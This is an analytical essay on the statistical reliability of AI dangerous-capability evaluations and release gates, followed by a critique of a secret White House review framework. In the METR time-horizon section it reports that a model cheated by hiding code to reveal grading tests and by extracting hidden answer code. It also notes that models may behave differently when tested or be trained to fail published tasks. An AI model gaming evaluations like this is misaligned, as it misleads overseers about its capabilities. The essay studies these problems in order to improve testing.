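A developer can also gain from luck within a single test by checking the results as they come in and stopping when they are favorable. Suppose it plans 100 runs but checks after every 20 and stops as soon as the difference from a rival model is significant at the 5% level. If the two models are equally good, it has about a 14% chance of finding a "significant" difference, rather than 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually get a significant result even if there is no real effect.

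This can happen without dishonesty. A tester under time pressure moves on to the next model if the result is clear after 40 runs, but does another 20 if it is unclear. Each decision is sensible, but together they make false alarms more common. An ordinary confidence interval has the same weakness if the tester recalculates it as data come in and stops once she likes the result.

### Registering, limiting and replacing attempts

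A tester can prevent many of these problems by writing down the plan before the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. A third party is useful when a public plan would reveal too much about a dangerous test. The entry should list every attempt, including abandoned ones.

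Horton and colleagues have argued that preregistration brings little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because researchers who can easily try another prompt or setting will be tempted to continue until one works. It also considers the worry that strict plans might prevent chance discoveries. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, where an unexpected behaviour may be the most important finding. Testers can still follow up such surprises if they report them separately from the planned result.

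A tester can register a plan before a model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) reports that researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, then registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026. They applied it to six models released later and used the first of these, Grok 4.20, for the main test. They could not have tuned the protocol to suit that model, because nobody outside its developer had seen it. A safety institute could fix its scoring and threshold in advance in the same way. It should leave its prompts and tools open to improvement, since outdated ones might make a new model look weaker than it is.

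Limits on submissions are another remedy, but they work only if the evaluator knows who is submitting. The ImageNet image-recognition contest allowed two submissions a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in less than six months, though the limit allowed about 48 in that time. An evaluator should therefore count submissions from a company, its subsidiaries and its contractors toward a single limit.

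The pass mark should rise with the number of attempts allowed. If a developer has five attempts and the evaluator wants at most a 5% chance that a bad model ever passes, the chance of a bad model passing on each attempt must be at most 1%. This makes the test harder for good models too, so a developer that is confident in its model would do better to ask for one attempt at the ordinary standard.

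Using new questions for each attempt keeps a developer from learning the test, but a bad model can still pass by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The evaluator can let the developer use one set of questions to choose its best version, then give that version a single try on an unused set. This reduces the chance of a lucky pass from 67% to 20%, and requiring a second pass on another unused set reduces it to 4%.

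### A test that allows a look after every run

Testers can also choose a method that stays valid however often they check the results. They start with an evidence score of 1 and multiply it by a likelihood ratio after each run.

For the network test, suppose the developer and the tester agree that a success rate of 50% is too dangerous and that 30% is acceptable. A failed break-in is more likely from the acceptable model, so it multiplies the evidence of safety by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4. A successful break-in multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The gate opens if the product reaches 20 and closes if it falls to 0.05.

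The total works like the money of a gambler who bets that the model is acceptable. If the true success rate is 50%, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the bets are fair. At any higher rate, the gambler loses money on average. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This result, Ville's inequality, limits the risk of a false clearance to 5%, even if the tester checks the total after every run and stops as soon as it reaches 20. If the model's true rate is 30% or less, the same reasoning in reverse limits the risk that the gate wrongly closes to 5%.

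| Runs so far | Break-ins so far | Evidence of safety | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.98 | Continue |
| 20 | 6 | 5.2 | Continue |
| 25 | 8 | 5.1 | Continue |
| 30 | 8 | 27.5 | Open the gate |

Four break-ins in the first ten runs leave the total evidence almost unchanged. The model breaks in less often over the next twenty runs, and five failed attempts in a row at the end take the total past 20, which opens the gate. A very weak model could have opened it sooner, since nine failed attempts in a row are enough. Six break-ins in a row would close it.

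The number of runs needed depends on the model's true rate. A model with a rate of 10% needs about a dozen on average, and one with a rate of 30% needs roughly 35, more than the 5 to 15 that the UK institute usually does. A model with a rate of 40% needs roughly 55 and has a nearly even chance of either result. That is acceptable if the developer and the tester don't mind which result such a model gets. Otherwise, they should set the limits closer together and do more runs. They should also set a maximum number of runs, after which an undecided model stays at its current release stage. This can't raise the risk of a false clearance, because reaching the maximum never clears a model.

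### Retries that count

The method can also replace the usual retry. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, designed a rule for drug approval in which the company decides after each batch whether to continue. If a batch of n trials has X successes, and the product must have a success rate of at least b, the evidence from that batch is:

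evidence = exp[X − n × ln(1 + b(e − 1))]

The regulator multiplies the evidence from each batch and approves the product once the result reaches its threshold. In an AI safety test, the rule could require a model to refuse at least 80% of dangerous requests. With b set to 0.8, a batch with 19 refusals in 20 requests gives evidence of about 5.5. Two such batches give about 30, which passes a threshold of 20.

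Suppose the first batch has only 14 refusals, which gives evidence of 0.037. An ordinary retry would let the developer discard that result. Here it stays in the total, so the developer then needs four batches with 19 refusals to pass, instead of the usual two. A good model can still pass after a poor batch, but retrying does not help a bad model on average.

This works only while the model stays the same. If the developer retrains it after a poor result, the new version starts again at 1. If ten bad versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be 40%. The evaluator therefore needs to register the versions. If it allows ten, it can keep the overall risk at 5% by raising the threshold for each from 20 to 200.

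Correlation between tests also affects how their results can be combined. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives the example of two laboratories whose tests of the same claim give evidence of 7.3 and 8.7. If the tests are independent, the laboratories can multiply these numbers and get about 64, well above 20. If the tests may share questions or mistakes, the laboratories can only take the average, which is 8. An official who multiplied overlapping results would therefore open the gate without enough evidence.

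### Choosing the next question

Safety testers often choose their next question based on what they have just seen. A fixed plan doesn't allow this, but Zhou and colleagues show how testers can do it by keeping a running total of the evidence. In their test, the tester bets on where the model will do badly and wins if it does. A tester who bets well needs few questions. In simulations where the model had a serious weakness, a tester who already knew where it was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 answers.

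They also tried the method on a system that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and drug use, from medical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. An automated tester that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones, which average accuracy could have hidden.

Failing to find a weakness in a model proves much less than finding one. In the simulations, testers with a fixed plan often looked in the wrong places and passed models that had a real weakness. A pass therefore depends on the tester as well as the model. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid method can declare a pass with useful power before the tester has used the search budget set at the start. A developer may end the search early only if the results are bad.

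All these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail in practice. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied related methods to real streams of forecasts, and one type of detector raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tried. The paper recommends first running the complete system on clean data and counting the false alarms.

For the network test, the main danger is a fault that affects many runs at once. If a broken tool makes every attack fail, even a dangerous model will pass the gate after nine failures in a row. Testers can guard against this by mixing in runs with an older model known to succeed, and discarding the whole batch if that model fails too. They have to write this rule down before they start, or it becomes another way to discard unwelcome results.

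## Early tests and scores that change

Even without broken tools or lucky retries, a test measures the model only as it was on the day of the test. By release, the developer may have trained the model further or given it better tools. The testers may also have changed the scoring, sometimes because they found a mistake. A gate can then correctly apply its rule to a score that no longer reflects the model.

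### What an early test can decide

Testers often work with an early checkpoint, because waiting for the finished model would leave them little time before release. Later training can add skills that the checkpoint lacked. The two AISI scores for Mythos Preview, for example, came from different versions of the model. In a short test window, testers may have time only for their standard prompts and tools, while a patient attacker would keep improving both. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

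Most of these problems lower the score on a dangerous-capability test, so an early test is better evidence for closing a gate than for opening it. If an unfinished model can break into a company network, the finished one probably can too, but the finished model may also succeed where the unfinished one failed.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold, two weeks before the company confirmed the rating. By then, OpenAI was already monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and evaluation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it, so a test at the end of development would come too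 late.

Testers at a deployment gate need the version that customers will get. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). METR published its findings on 26 June, the day the limited preview began. Outside testers can therefore test a finished model before its general release, at least when the developer wants them to.

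### Safety margins

A developer that has only an early score can leave a margin between that score and the threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules, says OpenAI includes "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better methods.

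The passage doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so an outsider can't tell whether a model just below a threshold would count as clear. A developer could work out a margin from its own records. Suppose a gate holds back any model with a success rate of 50% or more on the simulated network, and the developer tests an early checkpoint with 100 runs. Chance could make the score about 8 points too low. If earlier models gained up to 10 points between this stage and release, and better tools added up to 10 more, the developer should clear the checkpoint only if it scores about 22% or less. This limit is cautious because the three errors will seldom all reach their maximum together. A developer that finds it too strict can test the final version with the best available tools and drop most of the margin.

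A margin also has to be larger if one judgement is meant to cover later models. METR (2026) noted in January that its main measure of AI ability, the time horizon, had grown about sixfold in nine months. At that pace it grows about 1.8-fold in three months, so a clearance that also covers successors released within three months would make sense only for a model whose time horizon is at most a little over half the threshold.

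### Retest triggers

A margin covers the changes a developer expects. For unexpected changes, the developer needs retest triggers, which are events that oblige it to test again. OpenAI's framework nearly has such triggers. Before a release, the company writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine those reasons. But the passage describing this step neither lists the conditions nor promises a new test when one occurs. The framework also says only that risk assessment "may" continue after deployment.

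The wording could soon change. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance document in May, it explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Ali and colleagues propose a much stricter trigger in EnterpriseVal, their system for company AI. They freeze the whole system under test, including the model, its prompts, the documents it can search, its tools, its safeguards and the people who check its work. Any change requires a new evaluation. This closes most loopholes, since a model can become more dangerous without further training if someone connects it to a better tool. But a frontier developer may change its prompts every week, and a full evaluation each time would leave the testers no time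 for new models.

METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, suggests an approach that takes less work. METR had earlier judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of models copying themselves beyond human control. It extended this judgement to the new model because it found no risk-critical change in what the model could access, how OpenAI had built it or what the training rewarded. METR also checked that the model's abilities were in line with the trend.

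With conditions like these, a minor update needs only a short check, and a failed condition leads to a full test. The check should compare each update with the last version that had a full test, so that small gains can't add up unnoticed. Outside events should also trigger a full test, such as a serious jailbreak or evidence that similar models perform much better with a new harness.

### Three time horizons for one model

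Testers can also get very different scores from the same model without anyone changing it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long. METR gives each model about 230 tasks, usually with eight attempts at each, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

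Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is one half), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in these tests more often than any public model it had tried with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

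| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the two higher figures are far outside the range it can test. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. A gate with a 40-hour limit would let the model through under the first method and stop it under the other two.

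How to score cheating depends on what the gate is meant to test. If officials want to know whether a model can do honest software research, cheating should count as failure, because the model didn't do the work. If they want to know whether it can break into computer systems, extracting hidden code from the test environment is the sort of skill they are looking for, and they should count it as evidence of danger even if METR's usual method records a failure. Testers need to decide how to score cheating before the test. They should also keep the prompts the same, because METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

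METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was a reasonable response to a failed measurement, but some of the evidence came from the company whose model was under review.

### A correction and some reasonable alternatives

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The old method penalised large values of β, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds at most tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the time horizon. Removing the penalty cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A model at 12 hours could have dropped to 9.6 hours and passed a gate with a 10-hour maximum that had blocked it the week before.

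When METR then analysed the same kind of data in other ways, the results for Claude Opus 4.6, its top model at the time, varied a good deal.

| Analysis | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected method, all tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the estimated length of tasks | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

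In the second row, a better record gives a lower score. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve has to be flat to fit those failures, which lengthens the time horizon. Without those failures, the curve can fall more steeply, and the time horizon can shorten. A gate should not depend on a number that can fall when a model improves, unless it also uses a second measure.

METR suspects that the drop in the last row mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the score. Training on the public tasks might also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the research-engineering tasks that caused most of the difference.

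These changes look smaller when compared with METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. An official who used the whole interval would seldom have had to change a decision because a score changed. But many readers use only the central figure, and one of the method's main authors wrote in January that people often overstate its precision.

### One model on two harnesses

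Sometimes the difference is far too large for an interval to cover. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and published results from two harnesses on the same day. The standard harness is the same for all developers and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at several levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

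| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester who tried only low effort on the standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach 99.9%. Spending more would not necessarily have helped, since the low-effort run cost about $38,000 and the best run about $19,000. More reasoning would not necessarily have raised the score either, because on the standard harness the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

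ARC Prize now plans to report both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Readers can easily confuse the two. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra still had a very large lead, 62.7% to 7.8%.

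ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a tester of hacking skill faces the same choice of harness. A dangerous-capability gate should use the best harness that an attacker could plausibly obtain, because attackers don't have to compete on equal terms. The common harness is fairer for a shared evaluation that ranks developers' models. If a programme can test with only one harness and its results will feed a gate, it should choose the stronger one.

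### When the tasks are broken

Even when testers keep the model, the harness and the scoring the same, they can still find that the tasks were bad. SWE-bench Pro asks models to make changes to real software and runs hidden tests on the result. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended it as a replacement for an older benchmark. OpenAI retracted that advice after an audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

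An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents examined them and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken. Five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken. Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had caught, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

Some hidden tests lower scores by failing correct work that lacks details missing from the instructions. Others raise scores by checking too little and passing incomplete work. The engineers thought this second fault was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. On a dangerous-capability test, a score that is too low could lead to clearing a dangerous system, and one that is too high could lead to blocking a safe one.

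The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes. If 219 tasks are broken, only 512 are sound, so at least 75 of those passes must have come from broken tasks. The model's success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% to 100%, and more attempts would not have narrowed that range. OpenAI says accurate measurement matters for decisions under its Preparedness Framework. With a range this wide, no one could have applied a threshold of, say, 85% on this benchmark.

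### When the criterion is a rank

A rule could avoid fixed scores by covering "the top three models", which would keep up with progress automatically. But a model's rank can change because of what other developers do, and the top three change often.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If leads end at a steady rate, there is about a one in three chance that the leader will change during a 30-day government review.

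A rule that covers only the top three models would stop covering a dangerous model once rivals released better ones, as would a compute threshold that rises with the frontier. The top-three rule could also cover three versions of one company's model and miss a dangerous model from another company.

Rankings can change even when no new model is released. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch had put Claude Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch table has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, by 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven new benchmarks that feed into the index, which may explain the reversal. The confidence intervals run from 158.4 to 170.3 and from 158.2 to 169.2, so neither order means much. Further down the table, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 Pro are within a point of each other. If a rule required a third model, the choice among them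 might depend on a difference that is almost certainly noise.

Another ranking, the Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis, changed in June. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its most heavily weighted test a new panel of AI judges and raised the limit on an agent's turns from 100 to 250. This was probably an improvement, but a model that works well over long tasks could have moved up the ranking on the day of the change.

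Officials can still use a rank to decide which models to look at first. But once a model is covered, it should stay covered until a test of its own abilities shows that it no longer needs to be.

### How often the verdict reverses

Chance can change a verdict even when the model and the test stay the same. If a model's true score is exactly at the threshold, each test puts it above or below with equal probability. Two independent tests then disagree half the time. If q is the chance that one test puts the model above the threshold, the chance of opposite verdicts is:

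2 × q × (1 − q)

A model one standard error above the threshold has about an 84% chance (q) of passing each test, so two tests disagree about 27% of the time. The disagreement rate is the same for a model equally far below the threshold.

| Distance of the true score from the threshold | Chance that one test gives the wrong verdict | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard error | 31% | 43% |
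| One standard error | 16% | 27% |
| Two standard errors | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| Three standard errors | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With 100 runs of the network test, the standard error is about 5 points near the middle of the scale. A model that succeeds 45% of the time is one standard error below a 50% threshold. If testers run the test every month for a year, they can expect the verdict to change about three times even though the model stays the same. Using 400 runs each time would halve the standard error and reduce the expected changes to about one every two years.

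If two tests use the same network or the same weak prompts, the later one will reverse the earlier result less often than the table suggests, and officials might mistake this stability for accuracy.

### Two thresholds

Under a two-threshold rule, a model enters a status at one score and leaves it at another. For example, a developer could restrict a model at 50% and lift the restriction only when the score falls below 40%. Between those scores, the model keeps its current status. EnterpriseVal also uses two thresholds, but they sort systems into reject, limited use and wide use regardless of their earlier status.

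Where the second threshold is set matters more than how many reversals it prevents. The table compares three rules for two models, each tested monthly with 100 runs. A rate of 50% or more is too dangerous, so the model with a true rate of 45% is acceptable and the one with a true rate of 55% is not.

| Rule | Changes of verdict in twelve tests, model at 45% | Share of time the model at 45% is restricted | Share of time the model at 55% is cleared |
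|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 50% | 2.9 | 16% | 16% |
| Restrict at 50%, lift below 40% | 1.7 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Restrict at 60%, lift below 50% | 0.03 | 0.2% | 50% |

The second rule keeps the unsafe model off the market almost all the time but also restricts the acceptable one half the time. The third keeps the acceptable model's clearance very stable but leaves the unsafe one cleared half the time. A developer that wants to avoid disruption would prefer the third. The second is better for a severe danger, because it still restricts a model at the score where the danger begins and only makes it harder to regain clearance.

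The rule can be unfair. Two models with identical scores of 45% could have different statuses because one had a bad test last spring. The restricted developer should be able to ask for a larger test. With 400 runs, a true rate of 45% would usually give a score between 40% and 50%, which still wouldn't lift the restriction. The developer might therefore argue for raising the lower threshold as the test becomes more precise. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a lower threshold of 45% would be as many standard errors from the upper threshold as 40% was before.

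### Averages, minimum periods and fixed versions

Averaging the last four monthly tests also halves the standard error, without any extra runs. This is a sensible way to reduce reversals for a model that doesn't change, but it can delay detection when the model does change. If an update raises the true rate from 40% to 60%, a single new test would catch the increase about 98% of the time. The four-test average would be expected to reach only 45% after the first new test, 50% after the second and 55% after the third, so the model would probably keep its clearance for another month or two. The developer can avoid this delay by starting a new average after every update, but it then loses the benefit of averaging until the new version has had several tests.

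A minimum period of validity keeps a verdict in force for a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, whatever later tests find. Customers can then build on a model without fearing that it will be withdrawn the next week. But a model that becomes dangerous soon after clearance would also stay on sale until the period ended. The government suspended Fable 5 three days after its release. Under a strict 90-day rule, it would have had to wait another 87 days, however serious the jailbreak turned out to be. A minimum period is safe only if it applies just to routine retests and any retest trigger overrides it.

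Keeping the same version of a test makes scores comparable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists results from versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its task suite separately, so that readers don't mistake a change in the tasks for progress. Without fixed versions, a developer whose model failed could wait for the next revision and hope it was easier. But a fixed version also means that testers have to keep using a test after they have found faults in it or its questions have leaked. Keeping an old harness is worse, because attackers will have moved on to a better one.

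Testers can limit these problems by running both versions on the same older models before switching. If ten known models score about 8 points higher on the new version, testers have reason to raise the threshold by 8 points. This assumes that the change will affect a new model's score as it did the older models' scores. Astra's results on two harnesses suggest that it might not, so testers should run both versions on any model near the threshold.

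### Expiry dates

Unlike the other remedies, which make a clearance more stable, an expiry date makes it less stable, because the clearance ends on a set day unless the model passes a new test. An expiry date also does more than the other remedies to limit how long a model that has become dangerous can stay on the market when nobody has noticed the change. If the danger is equally likely to arise on any day, a model with a six-month clearance stays cleared for an average of three months after becoming dangerous, and six at most.

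| Remedy | Main cost | Could a newly dangerous model keep its clearance too long? |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | Models with the same score can have different statuses | Yes, if the score for restriction is above the danger level |
| Averaging over time | Slow response to real changes | Yes, unless each update starts a new average |
| Minimum period of validity | Later evidence has to wait | Yes, for the whole period, unless triggers override it |
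| Fixed test version | Old faults and tools stay in use | Yes, if the test no longer draws out the skill |
| Expiry date | Repeated testing | Only until the date, if the new test is good enough |

Expiry dates create a lot of work for testers. A programme that can run 12 full evaluations a year could keep only six models cleared if clearance expired after six months, and it would have no time left for new ones. METR already warns that, because of limited capacity, it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. Testers would avoid most of this work by running a short test at six months and repeating the full evaluation only if the result or a condition had changed.

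As with a temporary hold, whoever delays a test should not benefit from the delay. An extension of a few weeks seems fair if the testers caused the delay and no retest trigger has occurred. If the developer caused it, or has changed the model since its last full test, access should again be limited to vetted users until the new result is in.

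## Published rules, reasons and appeals

A developer can plan for retests and expiry dates only if it knows the rules. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models by 1 August 2026 but has not published it. Secrecy is a bigger problem when the tests are this uncertain, because people have better reason to accept a doubtful decision if they could read the rule beforehand and can have mistakes corrected.

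### A seven-page secret

The framework implements the voluntary reviews in Executive Order 14409. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), an official told Axios that some things may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

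Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from Axios' sources, and Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either term, and it excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer would have to restrict its employees' use of it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. If the report about employees is right, a review would delay sales and also make it hard for the developer's staff to improve the model's safeguards while they wait.

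Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal offices for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to many government records. The request covered the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of participants and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group sued the offices on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes on the group's behalf that frontier models should undergo rigorous tests.

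In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the refusal came despite the agreement.

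One of the records is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before its release. They date from 25 June, when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, to 17 September, so officials were still approving partners long after GPT-5.6 launched. The last record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its record of the framework's legal authority.

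The government gave several grounds for the refusal. It said the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a plausible reason to withhold them. It also claimed the national security exemption for the framework, but that exemption protects only properly classified information, and in August an official had called the framework unclassified. Either the official was wrong, the government has since classified the document, or the claim is weak. The government also claimed the exemption for internal deliberation, which normally protects drafts and advice, not a rule that officials already apply, but it claimed presidential privilege too, which can cover final documents.

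Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds when it reported the refusal in November. Congress may get the document sooner than the public, because FOIA's exemptions don't apply to Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and have promised to investigate AI companies. A committee could subpoena the seven pages, though the White House might resist.

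The administration's later steps do not replace the framework. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement, also voluntary, that six companies signed on 29 September. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but a company that complies may still not know how officials will judge its next model.

### De Mooy's five questions

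Just after the White House finished the framework, De Mooy proposed testing it by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it. The table compares De Mooy's answers with what outsiders knew in late 2026.

| Question | De Mooy's answer | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Officials publish the types of capability, the standard of evidence and the decision process | Reportedly closed-source models with advanced capabilities; the threshold is secret |
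| How long can review last? | A fixed maximum, then release unless the government invokes a legal power | Up to 30 days, with no public rule on when the clock starts or who can extend it |
| Who gets early access? | Whoever meets published criteria | No criteria and no official list |
| How can a developer contest a decision? | It gets written reasons, a stated way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | No public procedure |
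| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No regular reports |

The most contentious proposal is to allow a model's release by default when the review deadline passes. Otherwise, an agency can block a model simply by not finishing its review. The government would then have to name a legal power and state its reasons to keep a restriction in place after the deadline. In a voluntary scheme, this is already close to the legal position, because Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to stop a release.

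But release by default also means that a model can be cleared because there were too few testers. A model that has succeeded in 4 of 10 runs when time runs out is still about as likely to be unsafe as officials thought before the test, so releasing it to everyone would be risky. For severe dangers, the default should be release to vetted users, as with a temporary hold, and the deadline should be extended by any delay the developer causes.

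De Mooy would also limit officials to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to gather evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards. A closed list makes it harder for officials to apply informal pressure. Under these rules, they would have had to classify the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 as a limited deployment and explain it in writing. The weak point is the bounded delay, which officials could keep renewing, so the rules should allow only one per model version.

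Developers also need written reasons in order to appeal, because they can't challenge a decision they don't understand. De Mooy would let officials remove only narrowly defined national security details. Hickok (2026) warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without a security clearance might not learn how their own models scored. A right of appeal would be of little use to a developer that doesn't know its score, so the agency should always disclose the score and its interval, even if it keeps the tasks secret.

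Courts are often too slow for these disputes. Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes software for lawyers, lost access to Fable 5 during the June suspension. Its founder said in a sworn statement in the Protect Democracy case that the company sued on 23 June (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*). The government withdrew the order a week later. Legion regained access and dropped its case, but no judge had examined the government's reasons. An appeal body would need to rule within days, and officials should have to give their reasons even after they lift a restriction.

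De Mooy wants the public to get yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If the agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and repeated failures would end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

De Mooy also suggests letting companies say that their models completed the review, as a reward for taking part. This could mislead customers, who may take "completed" to mean "safe". Companies that say this should also have to state the outcome, including any conditions.

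### The case for secrecy

Publishing everything would be a mistake. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the benchmark tests ten ways into a power company's network, a foreign spy agency that obtains the list also learns which methods it omits.

A developer that wants a low score could also train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping the underlying skill. The model would then avoid a full review and be just as useful to an attacker. Both arguments are good reasons to hide the tasks and scoring methods, but much weaker reasons to hide the time limit or the name of the official who decides.

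Semafor offers a different defense of the White House, arguing that there is little settled method to disclose. It compares today's AI with the aircraft of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of regulation and better engineering. On this view, the reviews mainly give the government time to prepare for what is coming, and officials would want to keep findings about cyberattacks private anyway. The framework is only seven pages long, too short to set out much testing science, which gives the argument about method some support.

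Even so, immature methods don't justify hiding the procedure, though they are a reason to be careful about publishing a fixed score. Officials can state how long a review lasts or who hears an appeal without understanding how language models work. Poor methods also make appeals more useful, because more of the decisions will be wrong. By mid-September, officials had been telling companies for almost three months which partners could have early access, so they had working rules of some kind.

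Secrecy also makes the tests harder to fix. METR and OpenAI published enough about their tests for readers to see problems such as the faulty curve and the broken programming tasks. Outside researchers can't look for similar problems in a classified benchmark.

De Mooy points to export control as a way to have both openness and secrecy. For decades the US has published thresholds for sensitive goods, such as key lengths for encryption and processing speeds for computers, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. A company can look up whether it needs a licence without learning what the government can break. For AI, officials could publish a screen based on computing power or capability and keep their detailed tests secret.

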